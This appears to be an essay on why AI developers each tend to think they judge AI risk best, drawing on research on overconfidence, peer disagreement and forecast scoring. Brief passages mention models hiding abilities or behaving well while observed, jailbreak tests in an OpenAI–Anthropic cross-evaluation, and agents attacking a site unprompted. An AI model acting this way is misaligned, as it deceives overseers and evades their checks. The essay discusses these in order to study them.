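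In the experiment, groups of 12 to 16 people decided separately in each round whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and each of the others lost $10, so entrants as a group broke even when five too many entered. Ranks were random in half of the rounds, and in the other half they depended on a quiz or a set of puzzles that participants would take at the end. Camerer and Lovallo recruited some groups in the usual way, but told others in advance that people who were good at trivia could earn more.

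More people entered when the ranks depended on skill. The difference was much larger in the groups that had volunteered for a contest of skill, and there the entrants tended to lose money. Benoît and Dubra's argument implies that many people can reasonably bet on their own skill, but reasonable entrants shouldn't lose money on average. Participants seem to have forgotten that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo call reference group neglect. They hadn't simply overlooked the competition, since they predicted the number of entrants fairly well.

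AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A company may have exceptional researchers, enormous computing power and years of experience, and be right to think that hardly any organisation can match it, but the few that can are its rivals. Unlike the participants, developers know exactly who their competitors are and often try to hire their staff, which should remind them how good those people are. I therefore expect this neglect to be weaker among developers than in the experiment.

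A developer can be too optimistic about its methods even when it chooses them carefully. Suppose it has several possible ways of keeping its models safe, and its estimate of each one's value is as likely to be too high as too low. If it picks the method with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high, as the winning bid at an auction tends to be. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows that when all the options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty.

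A developer that understood this could lower its estimate, but Van den Steen (2004) proved in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that the optimism survives among rational people with different priors. Each person chose the method that looked best to her. If a rival chose a different one, she must think it is no better than hers and that the rival is too optimistic about it. The rival thinks the same about her. Everyone can therefore expect to do better than the others, even though they all chose sensibly given their own beliefs.

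Experience may not correct these misjudgments. Van den Steen (2002) showed in *Skill or Luck?* that such people tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, which slows their learning. A developer whose favoured method fails could blame an unusual attack, but see the same failure at a rival as proof that the rival's method was wrong.

Different priors can also make people overrate the precision of their estimates. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, also by Van den Steen, argues that people rely most on the evidence whose precision they overestimate. Suppose a developer has two independent sources of evidence, internal tests and outside research, each with a precision of 1, but believes that the tests have a precision of 1.5 and the research 0.5. It is right that the total is 2, but it gives the tests three times as much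 weight as the research. The variance of its estimate is therefore 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so its true precision is 1.6 and its overrating factor k is 2/1.6 = 1.25.

That is far below the 7.5 estimated for the finance chiefs, but the mistake also affects how the developer ranks itself against rivals. A rival that makes the opposite mistake, trusting the research three times as much as the tests, is exactly as accurate as the developer. By the developer's figures, however, the variance of the rival's estimate is 0.25²/1.5 + 0.75²/0.5 = 1.17, which is a precision of 0.86. Each company believes its own precision is 2 and the other's is 0.86, when both are 1.6. In this example, an overprecise company also rates anyone who weighs the evidence differently as less accurate than itself.

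Employees also choose which company to join. If a researcher has offers from three equally good companies and joins the one whose judgment she rates highest, she will on average overrate it by 0.85 standard deviations of her error and underrate the other two by 0.42. As a result, each company's staff rate their employer well above its rivals. Departures widen this gap. If the least impressed tenth of a company's staff leave, the average opinion of the company among the rest rises by about 0.2 standard deviations, even though nobody has changed their mind.

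Something like this has happened at AI companies. Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, and Coxon left Anthropic. But people also choose employers for the pay, the colleagues or the city, and some critics stay, as Hubinger has. So the sorting is incomplete, and it probably matters most for the founders and senior staff who decide whether to go ahead.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies a similar argument to founders. People who expect a project to succeed are more likely to attempt it, so it is no surprise when the head of a new company overestimates its chances. According to the supplement, some people already worried in 2015 that aligning a superintelligence might be as hard as launching a rocket, and none of them founded OpenAI. Yet Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had written shortly before its founding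 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The supplement argues that many people who said such things did not believe them deeply, but that is hard for anyone else to check.

### Money and status

Believing that one's own company understands the danger best is pleasant and profitable. It lets an executive see her pursuit of revenue and fame as a service to humanity, because she thinks a worse judge would otherwise be in charge. She may be sincere even if the belief is motivated, meaning that she holds it partly because she would like it to be true, whether or not she knows it.

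Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, explain why some optimism might persist even in people who suffer for their mistakes. Looking forward to a good outcome is enjoyable in itself, and a little too much optimism hardly changes one's decisions. In a simple version, a bias of size b adds gb to a person's happiness and takes away cb² through worse decisions. The cost depends on the square of b because small departures from the best decision do little harm. The bias that leaves her happiest is

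b = g / (2c)

which is above zero whenever optimism is pleasant at all.

Brunnermeier and Parker's examples include investors, who lose their own money if they are wrong, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on outsiders. If a developer bore only a tenth of the harm from its mistakes, c would be a tenth as large and the bias that suited it best would be ten times as large. Caballero and López-Pérez, in *Economic Models of Optimism*, reviewed the experiments and found abundant evidence that people's preferences shape their beliefs, but less support for the most specific predictions of such models. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

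*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, a 1995 paper by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, shows how a stake in the outcome can affect the way people read evidence. Students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same file and guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When the students knew their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When they learned it only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, so much of the bias evidently arose during the reading. Employees of an AI company always know which side they are on when they read safety test results, and many of them own shares.

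The sums at stake in AI are far larger than in any experiment, so this influence could be strong. But it is hard to separate from selection, because someone who was optimistic about AI from the start would have been more likely to join a company and get rich from it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, written by harsh critics of the industry, mentions salaries of six to seven figures and the attention of important people, but calls explanations based on such incentives somewhat overdone. Developers also sometimes act or speak against their commercial interests, as with Anthropic's training delay and Pachocki's admissions about OpenAI.

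### Why the Dunning-Kruger effect explains little here

People often explain overconfidence with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that those who are bad at something are also bad at noticing it. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell students on humour, grammar and logic. Students in the bottom quarter scored better than only 12% of participants on average, but thought they had scored better than 62%.

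Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that statistical effects could produce much of this pattern. Suppose people rate themselves 65 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and their self-ratings correlate with their ability at 0.29, the average that Zell and colleagues cite. People in the bottom quarter are on average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean in ability, so they would rate themselves at about 65 − 0.29 × 1.27 × 20 = 58 on average, when their true average is 12.5. Those in the top quarter would rate themselves at about 72, when their true average is 87.5. The weakest would look very overconfident and the strongest too modest, even though everyone in this example is equally poor at judging themselves.

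Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) analyzed intelligence test results from 929 people with methods that avoid this problem and found little sign of the effect. But Rachel Jansen and colleagues (2021) studied several thousand people and found that low performers were somewhat worse at telling whether their answers were right. So the effect may be real but smaller than it looks in the famous graph.

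The Dunning-Kruger effect is a claim about the least skilled members of a group. Frontier developers employ some of the most capable people in their field, and the top performers in Kruger and Dunning's study ranked themselves too low. Judging AI's dangers may be a different skill from building AI, and one at which everyone is a beginner. But then all the developers would be about equally unskilled, and the effect would not explain why each would look down on the others.

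### If every developer were honest and able

If every developer reported its beliefs truthfully and reasoned well from its evidence, the bias blind spot would disappear. Developers that knew one another to be honest would have no reason to discount one another's opinions more than accuracy required. They would also account for faults their rivals had caught without publicizing them, and remember that their rivals had reached the frontier too. But they would still not know what was in their rivals' internal records, so several could each reasonably believe they were the most likely to be the best until they shared their evidence.

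Financial motives are a harder case. Ordinary honesty would not correct a motivated belief, because someone who has talked herself into a convenient belief is not lying when she states it. She would need the ability to notice when a conclusion is too convenient, and the students Pronin and colleagues studied had little of that ability.

Even a developer that reasons well may also be slow to correct a mistaken view of its own skill. *Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine, 2024) models people who learn about their ability from their results and try harder when they think they are able. If they start out with accurate views of themselves and trying harder exposes them more to luck, those made overconfident by good luck learn little from later disappointments, because their results are noisy, while the underconfident recover quickly. The group therefore stays overconfident on average for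 a long time. If trying harder instead makes results more predictable, the group becomes underconfident. AI developers may be closer to the first case, since a confident company attempts larger training runs, and Pachocki reports that the results of larger runs are harder to interpret. The model concerns people's beliefs about their absolute ability, so it does not by itself explain why a developer would feel superior to a rival.

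Differing views about what matters would be the hardest cause of misjudgment to remove. A developer that specializes in interpretability and one that specializes in security could share all their files and still disagree about which ones mattered. Each would have chosen the methods that looked best given its existing beliefs, and its staff would have joined because they shared those beliefs. Each could go on believing that the other understood the danger less well without being greedy, vain or careless.

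## How a developer could test its own judgment honestly

Counting who was right in past disagreements is a poor way for a developer to test whether it judges danger better than a rival, because nobody knows yet who was right in most of them. The developer would have to decide those cases by its own opinions, so it would count itself right in all of them, and a rival using the same method would do likewise.

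Companies are unlikely to do this openly. But an executive does it in a small way whenever she thinks less of a rival's judgment because the rival released a model she would have held back, or says an outside expert has good judgment because he shares her worries.

### Counting disagreements as the other side's mistakes

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Elga (2006) explains what is wrong with this. Imagine that you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and each write down who won. You start out thinking you are equally good at this, and nobody tells you the results. Suppose that whenever you disagree, you are 70% sure your friend made the mistake, simply because the other opinion is yours. After 20 disagreements, you would have to be about 95% sure that you were right more often than she was. You can't learn that by comparing two lists, and your friend could use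 the same arithmetic to become 95% sure of the opposite. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is like testing your eyesight by looking at a wall, seeing red, and concluding that your eyes got the colour right.

Elga instead suggests asking how likely you would have thought you were to be right, before you considered the disputed question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. These can include how tired each of you was or how absurd you find the other's answer. If you and a friend split a modest restaurant bill and you get $28 while your friend gets $280, you can trust your own figure, because you would have expected beforehand that an answer you find absurd is usually wrong.

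Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle he calls Independence, which says that when you judge how much someone else's opinion is worth, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion on the same question. Otherwise you could dismiss any number of experts by saying that you are right and so they must be wrong. He also imagines a drug trial in which there is an even chance that you have taken a pill that makes people worse at algebra without their noticing. You should then trust your algebra less, even though you feel fine, but an onlooker who can solve the problem himself can ignore the pill. An executive whose fortune depends on her company's next release is in a similar position to yours in the trial. Her shares don't affect how dangerous the model is, but they give her a reason to trust her own reading of the test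 results less.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that someone who has reasoned correctly may rely on that reasoning. If another student in your seminar makes flimsy arguments week after week, you can reasonably conclude that he is not your equal, even if your only evidence is his arguments on questions where you disagree. Kelly accepts that nobody should favour an opinion merely because it is their own. He also thinks people who are right should become somewhat less confident when others disagree. A mathematician with a valid proof that all her colleagues independently reject should be less sure of it, because she knows she can make mistakes.

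### Two developers and one model

Suppose developers A and B have read the same test transcripts of a model whose weights anyone can download. The transcripts support an 80% chance that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, which is A's estimate. B's estimate is 20%. In earlier disagreements that later events settled, each was right about half the time.

By Elga's and Christensen's standard, neither company may treat this dispute as evidence that the other is less reliable, and both should end up near 50%. That seems unfair to A, which read the transcripts correctly. By Kelly's standard, A should end up between 50% and 80%, because the transcripts still count as evidence after both companies have given their opinions. Christensen replies that A and B would not be equally reasonable at 50%, because B would have adjusted for A's opinion without correcting its own original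 error.

Kelly's standard is hard to use as a test because B also believes it read the transcripts correctly. Kelly admits that failing to see the merit of an argument can feel just like hearing an argument that has none. He may well be right about which company is being reasonable, but neither company can use his view to find out. Independence is more useful here because A and B can follow the same instructions without already knowing who is right. A can still benefit from its better reading by marking the passages it thinks B misread and showing them to biologists who don't know which company said what. If the biologists agree with A, it has evidence that doesn't depend on its own opinion.

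A may also consider how it reached its estimate. Christensen imagines working out your share of a bill on paper, then several times on a calculator, and getting $43 each time. If a friend who seemed just as careful says $45, you can suspect that something is wrong with her, because you know that you aren't joking, lying or drunk but can't be sure that she isn't. A's managers likewise know whether they wrote their report sincerely, and may wonder whether B slanted its report to protect a product. But this inside knowledge matters much only when careful work almost never goes wrong. If you and your friend each did the sum once in your heads, an ordinary mistake is far more likely than a joke, and the two answers are about equally likely to be right. Judging whether a model could help build a weapon is surely more like doing the sum in your head. An executive also can't vouch for hundreds of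 colleagues as she can for herself.

Real disputes between developers are rarely about a single estimate. A and B may also disagree about whether laboratory tests predict what amateurs can do at home, whether models hide their abilities, and how far to trust a model's written reasoning. Elga discusses two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about most of the moral and political questions connected with it. He argues that once Ann sets all of those questions aside, she has no definite opinion left about how good a judge Beth is, so nothing requires her to move towards Beth's view. Christensen thinks Ann still knows something relevant, such as that Beth is intelligent and honest. In his view, Ann's reason to move towards Beth's view weakens gradually as they disagree about more questions.

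This lets two developers that disagree about everything keep their estimates easily, but it gives neither of them evidence of being the better judge. Christensen compares two rules. Under the stricter rule, you must move towards a critic unless you have an independent reason to think yourself better. Under the milder rule, you must move only if you have an independent reason to think the critic is your equal. He prefers the milder rule because, under the stricter one, a stranger in a foil hat could shake all your beliefs by disputing them all. The milder rule is a sensible standard for keeping an estimate, but a developer that overrules its rivals on the ground that it knows more is claiming to be the better judge, so it needs the independent reason required by the stricter rule.

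A developer can legitimately count a long run of disagreements against a rival, but only if it already had special reason to trust its own judgment. In Christensen's example, 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time and the rest are nearly always wrong. If your almanac comes from a very reliable publisher and contradicts a stranger's on 17 facts in a row, the stranger's is almost certainly one of the bad ones. A developer would need something like that publisher's reliability, such as a record of accurate forecasts. Even then, 17 disagreements that all stem from one assumption about AI count as little more than one disagreement.

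Philosophers still argue about the principle. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to it and rewords it to avoid them. *More hope for conciliationism* leaves open whether evidence of a person's own fallibility should change their view of the original question at all. Developers don't need to wait for an answer, because a record of forecasts checked against events is good evidence under Elga's, Christensen's and Kelly's views.

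### Hit rates and Brier scores

In the simplest check, a developer predicts 20 results before testing a new model, giving a range for each that it is 80% sure will contain the result. If the developer is well calibrated, about 16 of the ranges should contain the result. If only 11 do, its ranges are very probably too narrow, since a well-calibrated developer would do that badly only about 1% of the time, provided the results are independent.

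Under the bell-curve assumption used for the finance chiefs, 11 hits out of 20 imply an overrating factor k of about 2.9. Twenty ranges are too few to estimate k precisely, and two standard errors either way give values from 1.1 to about 9. The widths of the ranges also matter, because a developer could cheat by making 16 ranges too wide to miss and four too narrow to hit.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

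p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't do anything about the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so honesty is the best policy. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the expected scores are:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The forecaster who says 90% knows that the event is likely, but scores no better than one who knows nothing and says 50%.

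To compare their judgment, two developers would have to answer the same questions. Suppose that one is really better by 0.02. That is the gap between a developer whose probabilities are all correct and one whose probabilities are all 14 percentage points out. On any one question, luck matters much more than this. If the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of questions they need is

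n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 21² = 441

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a difference of 0.01, the number of questions needed rises to 1,764. A developer would need even more questions to show that it is the best of five, because it would have to beat four rivals.

Public forecasts accumulate too slowly for this. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, has graded 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. At ten a year, collecting 441 forecasts would take about 44 years.

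A developer can make hundreds of forecasts about every new model, but forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together. If questions come in batches of 20 about the same model, and the differences in score within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, developers need 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many questions as they would if the differences were independent, or about 2,100. They could still collect that many over a few years. A hit-rate test can show a developer that it is far too confident long before anyone can tell which company forecasts best.

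### Catastrophes and the questions that stand in for them

The Brier score works badly for the forecasts that matter most. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year, and a worried developer says 10% while a complacent one says 1%. In each year without a catastrophe, the worried developer scores 0.01 and the complacent one 0.0001. Lower scores are better, so the complacent developer leads until a catastrophe happens, and there is a 59% chance that it will still lead after five years. One catastrophe would erase a lead built over 17 quiet years, but the scores would hardly matter by then.

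Developers can break a catastrophic risk into steps and forecast them separately. A model can help someone carry out a biological attack only if it is able to give useful help, its safeguards fail, and someone tries and succeeds. A developer can score its forecasts of the first two steps within weeks. For example, it can forecast whether the model will match a trained biologist on a set of laboratory problems, whether outside testers will get round its safeguards within ten days, and whether its monitoring system will catch at least nine out of ten acts of sabotage that the developer has planted. A company that keeps getting these forecasts wrong has little claim to be the best judge of catastrophic risk.

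A company that answers these questions correctly has a better claim to be the best-informed actor, but the questions leave out the last step, and the list may not include the way harm eventually happens. A list drawn up in 2025 could easily have left out a swarm of agents attacking Hugging Face without being asked to. Forecasters may also do worst on the dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with what happened. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. One test is weak evidence, but it is a reason to score forecasts of dangerous abilities separately.

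Predicting small incidents may be the best substitute for testing a developer's judgment about catastrophes. Before each release, a developer could predict how many times in the next three months its agents would go beyond their instructions or users would get around its safeguards in a serious way. It would soon learn whether it was right, and the evidence would come from real use rather than a test. It is uncertain whether developers that predict small incidents well also predict large ones well, because a large incident might require a model that detects when it is being observed and behaves well until the stakes are high.

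### Recorded forecasts, dissent and blind review

A forecast is useful as a test only if the developer records it before seeing the result. Otherwise staff may remember having expected whatever happened. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a simple format. In each of five areas, including video and mathematics, it gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The author scored the forecasts in August with a lot of help from AI models. A company should have someone outside the project team set the scoring rules in advance, since staff could later argue about whether a safeguard "mostly held".

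Each employee should record a forecast separately, before any discussion. The company can then check whether its official estimate was more accurate than the forecasts of the people who objected to it, which it couldn't do if it had recorded only its final position. If the dissenters are repeatedly more accurate, the company has good judges and isn't listening to them.

Agreement among employees is weaker evidence than it looks. Kelly cites G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. Students had found their own teachers' arguments especially persuasive. Researchers who learned about AI safety from the same few colleagues may be no more independent than those students, so a developer would also have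 to ask people who had not yet heard what the rest of the company thinks.

Blind review tests more directly whether a company favours itself. Five developers could each write a risk assessment of the same public model, remove anything that identifies the author, and ask one another's staff to rate all five. If a company's reviewers put their own assessment first only when they know whose it is, the name is affecting their ratings. The organisers could also put false names on some copies and tell the reviewers afterwards. Reviewers might still recognise the author from a favourite method or turn of phrase. They might also reward good writing or the methods their own company prefers, so the assessments should include forecasts that can later show whether the reviewers picked the most accurate one.

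### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were slightly better than its own o3 model at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions meant to provoke false statements.

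Anthropic's results were mixed too. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that Anthropic rated o3 as better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more likely than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. Both companies published results in which a rival's model beat one of their own. This is encouraging, because a company that judged rivals only by its own opinions would have little reason to publish them.

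A company's tests still reflect its experience with its own models. To test how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that its human testers had devised to trip up particular OpenAI models, so it expected Claude to do well. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's team as writing that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature".

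The results describe the models but provide little evidence of how well either company judges them. In a future exercise, each company could also test its judgment by first writing down how it expects its own and its rival's models to perform. A company that was accurate about its rival's models but too hopeful about its own would learn something valuable. If one company predicted both sets of results better than the other over many rounds, it would have the kind of independent evidence that Christensen's principle calls for.

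Such exercises depend on goodwill between competitors. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* says that Anthropic withdrew the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use. Developers can do some cross-testing without waiting for an invitation or for an audit required by law or agreement. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, which the company released after the exercise. This free tool uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. But with only public access, a company can't relax a rival's safeguards to test the underlying model.

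### Outside ratings

A developer could also let outsiders compare it with other developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index. Seven experts graded nine companies for the latest edition, from the summer of 2026. Anthropic came first and led five of the six areas, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). But AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole did badly on existential threats, so a company can rank first and still be unprepared.

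The areas include transparency, safety frameworks and governance. A high grade in these is evidence that a company is careful and open, but weaker evidence that its forecasts are accurate. Krishan also mentions a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about it, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. The best-rated company can evidently lack important information about how its own product is used.

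Raters may also reason in a circle. If they believe that a responsible company takes the risk of extinction seriously, they will tend to give better grades to companies that share this belief, whether or not it is correct. But unlike a company's own staff, raters don't profit from its releases. They could also test accuracy if companies gave them sealed forecasts to open and score a year later.

### What training and feedback can do

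People can learn to be less overprecise, at least on questions like the ones they practise on. In a experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1980, people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A developer whose staff learn to predict benchmark scores accurately should therefore not assume that those staff can also predict disasters well.

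Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock (2016) studied four years of forecasting tournaments about world politics and found that less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11%. On a score of 0.20, that is an improvement of about 0.01 to 0.02, so a company might need many hundreds of questions to tell whether its own course had worked.

The way a company asks for estimates can also matter. In 2010 Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge found that people were much less overprecise when they had to give a probability for every possible range of answers instead of naming one range they were 90% sure of. Considering the whole scale presumably reminds them of outcomes they would otherwise ignore. A safety team could adopt this method right away with almost no effort. It may not eliminate overprecision, since the students in Moore and Healy's study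 also gave a probability for every possible score and were still too sure.

Feedback seems to work best when it is quick, frequent and hard to explain away. American weather forecasters learn every day whether it rained, and their probabilities of rain are very well calibrated. The finance chiefs got one result a year and barely widened their ranges after a miss. A developer can give its staff feedback more like the forecasters' by having them predict the results of every routine safety test. This should reduce k on such questions, but it won't show how the staff compare with a rival's unless both groups answer the same ones.

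### What insiders do know

Insiders seem to have better information than outsiders about how fast AI is advancing. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts covering 18 months. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had expected too little progress. The general public did worst, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

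The leaders have an advantage because they see unreleased models and know what they plan to build next. They also partly control the outcome. An executive who predicts a breakthrough can assign more people and computers to it, which a superforecaster can't do. The sample is also small, covering eighteen months of one boom, when anyone who habitually predicted rapid progress would have looked well informed.

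Todd compared company leaders as a group with other groups, so his result can't show whether OpenAI's leaders forecast better than Anthropic's or Google's. If all of them do well because they have seen unreleased models, each has reason to respect its rivals' forecasts more. A company can also know how capable its next model will be without knowing whether its safeguards will hold. The leaders erred slightly towards optimism. If they are equally optimistic about safety, they will underestimate the danger, and their forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores can't show whether they do.

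## What happens to go-ahead decisions when all overrate their precision

A developer with an overrating factor k of 4 treats its own evidence as four times as precise as it is. It therefore gives too little weight to its prior beliefs and to its rivals' beliefs. Either mistake can lead it to go ahead when it would otherwise have held back.

### A lower bar for going ahead

Suppose that most projects of a certain kind do more harm than good. Before studying a particular project, a developer has a prior for its value V with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. It then receives a signal x, which is V plus a random error that also has a variance of 1. The prior and the signal are equally precise, so the developer should give them equal weight and estimate the value at (x − 1)/2. This estimate is positive only if x is above 1.

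A developer that overrates its precision gives the signal k times as much weight as the prior:

estimated value = (−1 + kx) / (1 + k)

This is positive when kx > 1, so the developer goes ahead whenever its signal exceeds 1/k. With k = 4, any signal above 0.25 is enough.

Suppose the project is harmful, with V = −1. The signal then exceeds 1/k only if the error exceeds 1 + 1/k. For a calibrated developer (k = 1), the error must exceed 2, which has a probability of 0.023. For k = 4, the error must exceed only 1.25, which has a probability of 0.106. With five developers with k = 4 and independent errors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 0.428.

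| Overrating factor k | Signal needed to go ahead | Chance that one developer goes ahead wrongly | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.292 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.428 |
| 7.5 | 0.13 | 0.129 | 0.497 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.159 | 0.578 |

A developer with an infinite k ignores its prior, so the last row repeats the figures for actors that go ahead on any signal above zero. Doubling k from 1 to 2 adds 0.183 to the group's risk, more than raising it from 4 to infinity does. The finance chiefs' k was very uncertain, somewhere between 3 and 24, but the resulting probabilities range only from 0.38 to 0.55.

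The table covers only projects with a value of exactly −1. If we average over all the projects that the prior allows, including the good ones, a single calibrated developer gains 0.025 per project, and a single developer with k = 4 about breaks even, at 0.002. Five calibrated developers still gain 0.015, but five with k = 2 lose 0.07 per project and five with k = 4 lose 0.14. Both of these losing groups would do better if they turned down every project.

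Financial markets offer some evidence that people behave like this. *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading* (Daniel and Hirshleifer, 2016) uses the same weighting to explain why share prices overshoot. An investor who overrates good news pays too much, and on average the price later falls back. The paper also cites a 2005 experiment by Bruno Biais and colleagues, in which traders who overestimated the precision of their signals were more prone to the winner's curse and earned less.

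Optimists have the most influence when pessimists can't act. Investors who think a share is overpriced can bet against it by selling borrowed shares, but this is sometimes difficult or expensive, and then the optimists set the price. In 2002 Karl Diether and colleagues found that shares went on to earn lower returns when analysts disagreed more about the company's future earnings, as one would expect if optimists had overpriced them. Similarly, an AI developer that thinks a rival's project is harmful can't launch something that cancels it out. Unlike an overpriced share, which can fall later, a release of model weights can't be undone.

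### When the starting belief is neutral or hopeful

These results depend on the cautious prior. If the prior has a mean of zero, the estimate is kx/(1 + k), which is positive exactly when x is positive. A larger k then makes a lone developer more confident in its decision but doesn't change the decision.

With a hopeful prior of +1, a developer goes ahead unless its signal is below −1/k, so overrating precision makes developers with pessimistic signals too ready to hold back. If the project is good (V = +1), the chance that a given developer wrongly declines rises from 0.023 at k = 1 to 0.106 at k = 4. This hardly matters when any of the five can go ahead alone, because they will almost never all decline, but it matters a great deal when any of them can block the project. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes, such as those of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council,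 as the same curse in reverse. The probability that five developers with vetoes would block the good project is 0.109 if they are calibrated and 0.428 if k = 4.

Overrating precision can even prevent harm if the hopeful prior is wrong. When V is −1, five calibrated developers with a prior of +1 launch the project with a probability of 0.97, because the prior outweighs the warning in their evidence. With k = 4 they give the evidence more weight, and the probability falls to 0.72.

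People who found a company to build AI probably expect most of its projects to turn out well. For such a company, an overly optimistic prior may be a bigger danger than overrating the precision of its signal. Overrating that precision would then do most of its harm when the company hears that its rivals disagree.

### Weighing one's own estimate against four others

Say that a developer's signal puts a project's value at +1.5, while each of four rivals puts it at −1. All five are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and none has a strong prior. The fair estimate is the plain average, (1.5 − 4)/5 = −0.5, so the developer should hold back. But if it credits itself with four times the precision of each rival, it gives its own estimate a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 1:

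(4 × 1.5 − 4) / 8 = +0.25

The developer goes ahead, even though it has taken a weighted average of everyone's views, as a careful judge would. Any k above 2.67 gives the same result here. If the developer overrated its rivals' precision as much as its own, the weights would be equal again and it would hold back.

In experiments, people's preference for their own estimates is milder than that. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer, and then revised their own. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the advice deserved a weight of about 0.5. Participants gave it 0.36 when they had to learn from feedback how good each adviser was. A second group, who were told their own accuracy and the adviser's, gave it 0.35.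 Those weights would suit people about 1.8 times as precise as their advisers.

With a ratio of 1.8, the developer in the example would arrive at −0.22 and still hold back. But the experiments involved one adviser at a time. If the developer treated its four rivals as a single outside opinion and gave that opinion a weight of 0.36, its estimate would be 0.64 × 1.5 − 0.36 = +0.6. The average of four independent rivals should get a weight of 0.8. A developer could easily make this mistake if it thinks of "the rest of the industry" as a single source of opinion.

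The participants discounted advice even though they didn't think they were more accurate than their advisers. When asked after each round of the first experiment, they put their own accuracy at 55% on average and their advisers' at 56%. They also had no reason to suspect the advisers' motives, since the advisers were openly artificial and had nothing to gain. Even when an adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, people's final answers were less accurate than the advice, by 6 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second. An executive may therefore sincerely say that a rival judges danger at least as well as her own company does, and still give the rival's warning too little weight.

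Overconfident participants discounted advice more than others did. In markets, such discounting also harms people who judge well. In *Volume, Volatility, Price, and Profit When All Traders Are Above Average*, Odean uses a theoretical model to show that overconfident traders can make a market react too little to what rational traders know.

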